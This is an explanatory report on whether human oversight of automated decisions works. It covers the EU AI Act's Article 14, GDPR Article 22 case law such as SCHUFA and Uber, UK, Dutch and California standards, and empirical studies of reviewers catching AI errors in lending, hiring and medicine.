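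An employer can also take on the vendor's duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates its own AI agent to sift CVs. (An AI agent carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.) That organisation can become the provider, with all the design duties of that role. A human resources department that quickly sets up such an agent may not realise that it has become a provider of high-risk AI.

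Suppose the tool gives a well-qualified nurse a score of 41 because of a two-year career break, and ranks her 312th. The recruiter is trained, has the authority to interview her and could open her CV with one click, but works from the top of the list and never reaches her. The vendor supplied the means to override the ranking and the employer supplied a competent person, so it is not obvious that either broke the rules.

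### How effective is effective?

The nurse's case is difficult because Article 14 is mainly about what overseers are able to do. It requires a system that people can oversee "effectively", but it does not define that word, set a limit on missed errors or provide a test. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which would fit the article's aim. A regulator who adopted this proposal would still have to decide how large the reduction must be.

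How often a recruiter overrides a tool's ranking doesn't show whether their oversight works. A recruiter who never overrides it may have an excellent tool or may be inattentive, and one who overrides it often may be correcting mistakes or adding their own prejudices. A better check, which the Act does not require, would be to slip in some CVs that experts have already assessed, give them the wrong rank and count how many the recruiter notices.

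This vagueness can reasonably be defended, because a limit that suits a CV-screening tool would not suit a gas network, and EU product laws commonly set general requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. It is not yet clear whether the standards and guidelines will supply that detail.

The Commission's draft guidelines cover only whether a system is high-risk, so they do not explain what human oversight must achieve. They are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission must issue further guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, but the amended Act sets no date for them.

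The draft comes closest to describing good oversight in a passage on systems that are exempt from the high-risk category. A system that compares finished human decisions with past patterns can be exempt if it does not replace or influence those decisions without "proper human review". The European Commission says this review should be "meaningful and comprehensive" and should consider the elements that went into the original decision, along with the system's result. This is more than the Commission has yet asked of people who oversee high-risk systems.

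A technical standard may add more. The European Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act. The Commission's *Understanding standardisation AI Act* explains that it then reviews each standard and can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which creates a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show otherwise.

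The German standards body DIN published prEN 18229-3, the draft standard on human oversight, in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market, so it will probably help vendors more than employers and banks. Because the draft is not specific to any sector, as DIN states, it is unlikely to set a single limit on missed errors, though a standard could still require each provider to choose a limit and test against it.

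The standard was expected from the start to set out methods. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, predicted structured ways to turn the legal duties into engineering and governance measures. A company could follow such a method carefully while its recruiters still miss most of the tool's mistakes. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guidance on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*, but companies that follow it do not get the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard gives.

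The standards are also late. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure that lets them skip the final vote on a standard if the public enquiry goes well, and defer comments to the next version. Even so, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that a draft on quality management, meaning a provider's internal procedures for complying with the Act, failed to win enough approval in an enquiry that closed in January 2026. That standard gained legal effect in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard on oversight does not yet have legal effect.

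The people who write the oversight standard may largely decide what "effective" means in practice. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### The delay

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems on the list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to systems in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The CV tool and the bank's scoring software are stand-alone systems, so the rules apply to them from 2 December 2027.

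The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. They argued that keeping the original date would have raised costs considerably and put the effective application of the rules at risk. For example, a vendor might have redesigned its product in 2026 and then found that the standard required something else. The law firm William Fry, in *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, calls this justification "defensible on its own terms" and notes that the duties themselves have barely changed.

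One argument against the delay is that it treats all the duties alike. A technical standard helps a vendor design an interface, but an employer doesn't need one to pick a competent recruiter and give them the authority to disagree with a ranking. Employers depend partly on the vendor's instructions, but they could have started carrying out their Article 26 duties on the original date. In the meantime, the Act lets member states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

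A more serious objection is that the high-risk rules do not apply to a system already on the market before the start date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the amendment, this exemption clearly covers every copy of the same model. A vendor that first sells a CV tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same tool for years without meeting Article 14, and employers that use it do not have to meet Article 26. The delay therefore gives vendors 16 more months to put systems permanently outside the rules. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

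How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Vendors update software often, so many tools may lose their exemption quickly. But the exemption gives vendors a reason to leave an old tool unchanged, or to describe a large change as a small one.

The Commission had proposed to link the start of the rules to when standards and other support were ready, but legislators chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and slow work on standards cannot postpone it. But if the oversight standard is still unfinished in December 2027, vendors will have to work out for themselves what effective oversight means.

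## When does human involvement in an automated decision count?

Article 14 of the AI Act is about whether people can oversee a system, while Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, is about whether a person took part in a particular decision. A customer refused by a bank has extra rights if nobody took part but mostly loses them if somebody did, so a lot depends on what the bank may count as taking part. The legal standard, usually called meaningful human involvement, is whether a person really took part in the decision or only approved a machine's output.

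### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically, which is almost exactly the refused customer's case. An online shop that automatically chooses which shoes to show a visitor also decides without a person, but the effect is hardly significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

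An organisation may make such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must offer human intervention to anyone who asks for it, and a law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

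The legal result therefore depends on whether a person is involved before or after the decision takes effect. If an officer takes a real part in the refusal, Article 22 does not apply. If the software refuses the customer within seconds and an officer only looks at complaints, the refusal is still solely automated, and it is lawful only if one of the three exceptions applies.

A person's position in the process cannot settle whether their involvement counts legally. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, as Baum and Laux note, but even someone who just gives a routine signature fits that description.

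### Why organisations add a nominal reviewer

If the bank doesn't want to rely on any of the exceptions, offer reviews or explain the logic of its score, its cheapest option is to employ someone to click "confirm". One person confirming 200 refusals a day would handle about 44,000 a year, so each one would cost the bank very little. If that click counts as human involvement, Article 22 no longer applies to the refusals, even though the customer is no better off.

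In 2018 guidelines, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, then called the Article 29 Working Party, warned that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Courts do not have to follow these guidelines, and for several years it was unclear whether they would.

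### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted the article in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score, and it gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision about her, since it only supplied the score and the bank decided whether to lend.

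The Court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

The Court rejected SCHUFA's reading mainly because it would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if the person affected never objects.

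A bank therefore cannot take an outside agency's score out of Article 22 by having a clerk confirm whatever the score indicates. The more closely the clerk follows the score, the clearer it is that the agency made the decision. Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 to similar practices. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, Austria's data protection authority found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in 2025, and in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automatic credit checks before site visits.

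The Court did not define "strongly", so a bank that departs from the score in one case out of ten can dispute whether the term applies to it. The Court also left open what a reviewer must do for their involvement to count, because it had no need to decide this. That question matters most when a bank calculates its own scores, since there is no outside agency to hold responsible and whether the decision was solely automated depends on what the bank's officer did.

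### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had dealt with human reviewers more directly in April 2023. Four Uber drivers lost access to their accounts after the company's software flagged suspected fraud, and they argued that the software had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that a specialist team had examined the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021.

The appeal court reversed that result for three of the four drivers. Turki (2026) explains in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The court described the human involvement as little more than a symbolic act.

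The court expected Uber to prove that its reviewers had not been careless, and Uber could not do so, although the court did not establish that they had been. Putting the burden of proof on the company is sensible, because a driver cannot find out what happened in its risk department. Under the same rule, an officer's name on a bank's refusal proves little without some record of what the officer looked at.

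In related cases, drivers for Uber and for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, asked for their data and for an explanation of how the platforms' software affected their work. Six Uber drivers wanted to know about matching, pricing and ratings. The appeal court ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. Its reasoning also relied on Article 22, because the GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic involved applies to decisions which that article covers. If nominal human review were enough to take a decision outside Article 22, drivers could lose the explanation as well as the right to a real review.

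### The 2026 fine

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that received the original complaint, attributes the finding against Uber to "the complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

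The case began when 171 French drivers went to a human rights organisation. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%. Uber has appealed. Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that Uber considers the amount disproportionate and says that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

The fine shows that ignoring Article 22 can be expensive, but it is less helpful on what counts as human involvement, because the authority found that nobody was involved at all. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at the decisions first. A company could take that to mean that a brief look is enough, and the Amsterdam judgment is a better guide to why it would not be.

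### Has the EU amended Article 22?

As of early December 2026, the EU's proposed changes to the GDPR have not become law. They are part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws that the European Commission published in November 2025. The part on AI became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the GDPR part is much further behind (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The governments of the member states agreed their position in the Council on 21 October 2026, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its own in February 2027. The Council and Parliament can negotiate only after that.

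The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It also wanted to make the contract exception easier to use. At present, a driver can argue that an automated decision was not "necessary" for the contract because a person could have made it just as well. Under the proposal, that argument would no longer be enough on its own.

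Governments resisted the first of these changes. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), rewrote the article but kept the "right not to be subject". In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) reads this as preserving the prohibition that the Court of Justice recognised in SCHUFA. The draft moved the point about human alternatives to a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but does not bind in the same way. That recital adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

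Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the Commission's proposal to the Uber case. According to Turki, they concluded that Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers. That is probably right, but Uber would still have had to offer human intervention to drivers who asked for it, because the proposal keeps that duty.

The change might even reduce the number of nominal reviewers, since a company that can lawfully automate a decision has less reason to claim that a person made it. The institute's other concern, which seems more serious, is that the Commission also proposed letting organisations refuse some requests for personal data, such as those from workers seeking evidence for an employment dispute. Drivers used such requests to find out how Uber's systems worked, and without these requests it is very hard to show that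 a reviewer does nothing.

### Newer tests in Britain, the Netherlands and California

Britain has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but it lets ministers make regulations about what does and does not qualify.

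The Act also lets organisations make most significant decisions automatically without relying on one of the three old exceptions, as long as they inform the people affected, hear their views, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. A British bank therefore gains less than a German one by claiming that a person was involved, though tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

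Organisations have had to look to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, for the detail. Its guidance on AI, written under the older law, requires reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation, have the authority and competence to go against it, and consider all the available data. The ICO warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

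The Dutch authority opened a consultation on its draft guidance in March 2025. According to PPC Land, the draft states that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use that authority when there is reason to. The draft also covers reviewers' working conditions, including time pressure and the design of the screen they use.

California's privacy agency defined human involvement in binding regulations, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027 when they use automated technology for significant decisions. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A business without such a reviewer must generally notify people beforehand and either let them opt out or let them appeal to a qualified person. The rules will probably matter more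 to job applicants than to the refused customer, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold on borrowers, which a federal law covers.

| Criterion | Britain (ICO guidance) | Netherlands (draft guidance) | California (regulations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | All available data and other relevant factors | Enough to assess the individual case | The output and any other relevant information |
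| Competence | Able to interpret and question the recommendation | Understands the system and its limits | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Authority | Can go against the recommendation | Can overrule it, and does so when warranted | Can make or change the decision |
| Time | No separate condition | Time pressure can undermine a review | Not mentioned |
| Independence | Must not routinely follow the system | Must be more than a rubber stamp | Not mentioned |

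All three tests include information, competence and authority. These are also the easiest to document, since a bank can produce a training certificate and a job description. Time and independence are harder to document, and only some of the tests cover them. The Amsterdam court also considered whether anyone had heard the person affected, which is not in the table. A driver may know why a journey looked suspicious even when the reason isn't in the data.

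### The Joint Committee's finding

In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published a report on AI after an inquiry of more than a year. Its summary of the report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), states that "the mere presence" of a human in the loop is not sufficient for meaningful involvement or intervention. The committee wants Parliament to strengthen and clarify the rules on automated decisions, as part of a wider call for an AI Bill and a single regulator.

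In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) writes that the committee would instead expect a reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

Independence in this sense is hard to achieve. Baum and Laux point out that one person may form a judgment separately from the machine while another in the same position relies on its output to form theirs. An officer who sees "refuse" in red at the top of the screen before opening the file is already influenced by the machine to some extent. A bank could hide the score until the officer has reached a provisional view, but this would take longer and lose much of the saving the bank bought the software for.

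The committee can only make recommendations. The government was due to reply by 14 November 2026 but had not done so when campaigners wrote to the prime minister later that month, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also records that the deadline passed with no commitments.

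### One reviewer and 200 refusals a day

Suppose a loan officer approves 200 refusals in an eight-hour day, an average of 2 minutes and 24 seconds each. She has had training on the score and can reverse a refusal without asking anyone. Her screen shows the score and the software's recommendation. She could open the customer's full file, but reading it takes ten minutes, so she almost never does. In the past month she has approved about 4,000 refusals and reversed none.

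The bank's reviewer has the competence and authority that the EU guidelines of 2018 call for, but she does not consider all the relevant data, as they also require, so the refusals are probably still solely automated. If the score comes from an outside agency, the result is similar under the SCHUFA judgment, but for a different reason. The bank plainly draws strongly on the score, so the agency has itself made a decision.

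The bank would probably lose before the Amsterdam court. Unlike Uber, it could prove that its reviewer had authority, but it could not show that she had used enough information, and nobody had heard the customers' side.

In Britain, her record of 4,000 agreements would be a problem under the ICO's guidance unless the bank could show that she had really assessed the cases. The software might have been right every time, but her clicks alone would not be enough evidence of that. If her review did not count as human involvement, the bank could still refuse customers automatically as long as it provided the required safeguards. The Dutch draft would count against her more directly, because her workload gives her no realistic chance to use her authority.

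She comes closest to passing California's test, assuming the rules applied to her bank. She knows how to use the output and can change the decision, and fails only because she does not analyse other relevant information. If the bank added a half-page summary of each file to her screen and she glanced at it, its lawyers could plausibly argue that she now met all the conditions, in the same 2 minutes and 24 seconds. She would still fail the Joint Committee's standard, because her view would be little more than the software's output.

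Cutting her load to 20 refusals a day would give her 24 minutes for each, enough to read the file and call the customer. She would then probably pass all of these tests, but none of them would require the bank to check whether she reversed the right refusals.

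## Do human overseers catch AI errors?

Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 loan applications, and 100 of the refusals are wrong. A loan officer reviews them all. She catches 40% of the errors, but she also overrides 5% of the 900 correct refusals and lends to people who can't repay. She corrects 40 decisions and spoils 45, so her review raises the number of errors from 100 to 105.

This officer is eight times as likely to override a wrong refusal as a correct one, so she isn't especially careless. But the software makes nine correct refusals for every wrong one, which gives her many more chances to do harm than to help.

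### How good does a reviewer have to be?

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. As a share of all cases, the review removes *c* × *e* errors and adds *f* × (1 − *e*) new ones. It therefore reduces the total only if:

*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for each wrong one, which rises as the AI improves. The table shows what happens if the same officer, who catches 40% of errors and makes 5% of correct decisions wrong, reviews increasingly accurate software.

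| AI's error rate | Errors per 1,000 before review | Errors per 1,000 after review | Ratio of *c* to *f* needed to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 160 | more than 4 |
| 10% | 100 | 105 | more than 9 |
| 5% | 50 | about 78 | more than 19 |
| 1% | 10 | about 56 | more than 99 |

The overseer reduces errors only if the software is wrong more than about 11% of the time. With the best software in the table, she increases errors more than fivefold. She might also perform worse with better software, because its remaining errors may be subtler and it is hard to stay alert for rare events.

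The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. If the bank considers a wrongful refusal twice as harmful as a bad loan, the officer's review of the original 1,000 refusals is worthwhile because it cuts total harm from 200 units to 165.

The bank could also ask her to review fewer cases. Suppose the 200 refusals with the software's lowest confidence scores contain 60 of the 100 errors. If she reviews only those, she corrects 24 errors and turns 7 correct refusals into errors. That leaves 83 errors and takes a fifth of the time.

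Real reviewers can perform worse than this officer. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. Overriding every rating they disagreed with would have helped only if the system was wrong more than 18.5% of the time.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

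The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment with bankers and human resources staff in Italy and Germany to test whether overseers prevent discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results, and the team's earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), describes the design in detail.

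The team first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants did as many sums as they could in five minutes, which represented job performance. They also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to repay, which represented creditworthiness.

The researchers then trained two kinds of AI system to predict these results. A "generic" AI used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men and Germans. A "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

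Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with grades from one of the two AIs. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had, and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. They also paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

The professionals mostly ignored the AI's advice. Even when the advice favored one applicant by the widest margin, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

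This cost them money. Bankers with the generic AI earned 110 points on average and would have earned 120 by always following it. Those without AI earned 109, no better than choosing at random. The 10-point gap may be somewhat overstated because the team did not test its AI models on separate data, but the professionals clearly gained little from the advice.

Even so, the advice affected whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they tended to favour women. Gaudeul and colleagues found that both AIs reduced this bias against men, and that among male professionals the generic AI turned it into a bias against women. In their executive summary, they write more broadly that the generic AI "introduced a bias against women".

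The generic AI shifted choices against Italians, especially among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias when they chose alone. The fair AI did not change German professionals' bias against Italians.

The Centre's accounts emphasise different findings. A news article, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), stresses that overseers followed the fair and the generic AI equally often, but not that they rarely followed either. A reader could easily conclude that the professionals deferred to the machine. The conference paper instead concludes that they showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. The EU AI Act's article on oversight mentions only automation bias, and a warning about that would not help a banker who already ignores most of the AI's advice.

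The experiment is a limited test of oversight because the professionals saw the same six facts about each applicant that the generic AI used. They had little to add except their own preferences. A loan officer who can read the file and call the customer might do better, but one who approves 200 refusals a day from a screen is in much the same position as the people in the experiment.

In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

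*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar problem in a 2019 criminal justice experiment. Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files, some with an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in participants' decisions.

### Are people and AI better together?

The best summary of the earlier research is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

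On average, people working with AI did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. An organisation that cared only about the results these studies measured would usually have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

Much depended on which one was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone. One set of experiments in the meta-analysis used the same method for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each of these two:

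| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the hotel task, people made four more right answers wrong per hundred than they corrected, while in the bird task they corrected 17 more per hundred than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. If so, oversight works best on the tasks where people least need AI, and it should get weaker in any field where AI becomes better than people.

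They also found that showing people an explanation of the AI's output, or how confident the AI was, made no significant difference on average. This is a problem for laws and guidelines that rely on explanations to make oversight work. However, the results varied widely between experiments, and most came from artificial tasks in which a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer.

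The AI systems in these experiments are now old, but newer studies have found similar problems. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, including 76 that it got wrong. Showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the AI got right, but produced no significant gain on those it got wrong.

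People do better when they can check the AI's work against evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is about debt cases that a creditor can win because the debtor never responded. Reviewers checked whether each claim met the legal requirements, using an AI tool that cited the relevant evidence. With the tool, their accuracy rose by 6% and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They also made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance at the time the lender wrote off the debt. But these gains are relative to people without AI, the easier of the two comparisons in the meta-analysis.

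AI agents can be harder to check because they take many steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read through an agent's steps.

### Doctors who use AI

Medicine has some of the most careful evidence, because medical researchers often run randomised trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews nine main studies of doctors using AI. AI helped with detection tasks, such as finding growths in the bowel. In one trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 55% of colonoscopies with AI and 40% without it.

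In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, by contrast, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors had access to better answers than their own but made little use of them, much like the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

Doctors can also follow bad advice. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 doctors could consult ChatGPT about six fictional patients. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice for half of the doctors, who scored significantly lower than the rest, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

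A more specific warning worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on tests and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated the recommendation's accuracy. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

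This is promising, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Half of the cases also contained errors, far more than a hospital would accept from a working system. AI models also produced the traffic light, so the doctors still relied partly on AI to judge when other AI output might be wrong.

Not every study finds that doctors copy AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers could not reliably tell from doctors' notes which doctors had a chatbot's help. This suggests that the doctors kept using their own judgment, though it does not show whether they caught the chatbot's mistakes.

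Over time, doctors may lose the skill they need to oversee AI. One study in Sánchez's review compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez treats this as an early signal rather than an established effect, because other things may have changed in that period. If the effect is real, a hospital that tests its doctors only when it buys the software could overestimate how well they will catch errors a few years later.

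### How Swedish breast screening divided the work

A large Swedish trial of breast screening shows how a hospital can use AI well without asking people to check every output in the same way. Lund University explains that two radiologists read each mammogram in standard screening, and that radiologists are in short supply. In the trial, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

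*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, and standard screening found 73.8%. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. According to Sánchez, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI.

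The design is similar to the bank's, which sends only its doubtful refusals to the loan officer. The hospital assigns a second radiologist to the examinations most likely to show cancer, where a second reading is most valuable. At least one radiologist still read every examination, so the AI did not replace human judgment about any woman.

However, the trial doesn't prove that the radiologists caught the AI's errors, because it compared radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists and had no group of women whose mammograms were read by AI alone. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how often screening found cancers that would never have caused harm.

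A bank would find this approach harder to copy. A cancer that screening misses will often show up later, so a hospital can learn which decisions were wrong, but a bank that refuses a customer a loan never finds out whether they would have repaid it.

### Who benefits from weak oversight?

The researcher Ben Green argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his view that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argued that they therefore "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

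For example, a welfare office might want to use software that often wrongly accuses people of fraud. Critics object, so the office promises that an official will check every accusation. The software then seems acceptable, and the office starts using it. If the official can't recognise the wrong accusations, people will still be wrongly accused, even though the promise has settled the critics' objection.

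In the meta-analysis, people with AI usually did better than people alone, so software with weak oversight may still be better than an official with no software. That is a reasonable argument for using some systems, but it depends on how good the software is. An office that makes this argument should have to justify the software by its record. It can't also count the official as a safeguard unless it has evidence that the official catches errors.

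Weak oversight can also harm the overseer, who can be blamed for a failure they had little control over. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

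After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable. The backup driver, who had been watching a video, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that mostly drove itself. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of an illusion of control when an organisation gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

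### What could make oversight work?

Most proposals begin with the overseer's working conditions. The European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance, as Fox Rothschild (2025) summarises it, calls for operators who can override a system "without fear of repercussions", have the information they need, and use a clear interface. A bank that penalises loan officers whenever they approve a loan against the software's advice would fail the first condition.

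These conditions are probably necessary but not sufficient. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could reject any recommendation and could see how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, but they still did no better than people without AI.

Gaube and colleagues go further in their 2026 framework, which grew out of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They rank the three standards for oversight mentioned earlier from least to most demanding:

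- **Handover:** to take over safely when the AI fails, a person must already know what is going on.
- **Error detection:** success depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the person is able to spot it and whether the available intervention works.
- **Synergy:** a person must override the bad outputs and also leave the good ones alone.

The loan officer in the opening example achieves some error detection by catching 40 wrong refusals, but she falls short of synergy because she also overturns 45 correct ones. A regulator who counted only the errors she caught would miss the 45 she introduced.

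The framework also divides oversight into several layers. One person might check individual outputs as they appear, while developers look for patterns across thousands of cases and compliance staff enforce the rules. These layers matter particularly for detecting discrimination. An officer who reads one refusal at a time is unlikely to notice that the software refuses women more often than similar men, but an analyst with a year's data could. The framework is still a proposal, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight.

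Green also wants institutions to take over much of the responsibility. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and the public could review its case before the algorithm went into use. The Joint Research Centre's team recommends that organisations monitor the final decisions, review overrides for bias and tell overseers how well they are doing. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous assessment of whether human control is effective, which would also help detect loss of skill.

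Testing overseers before a system goes into use can also provide this evidence. A bank could mix known errors into a set of past cases, much as a recruiter could be tested with wrongly ranked CVs. The bank should count both the errors its officers catch and the correct decisions they override, because an officer who overrides everything would catch every error.

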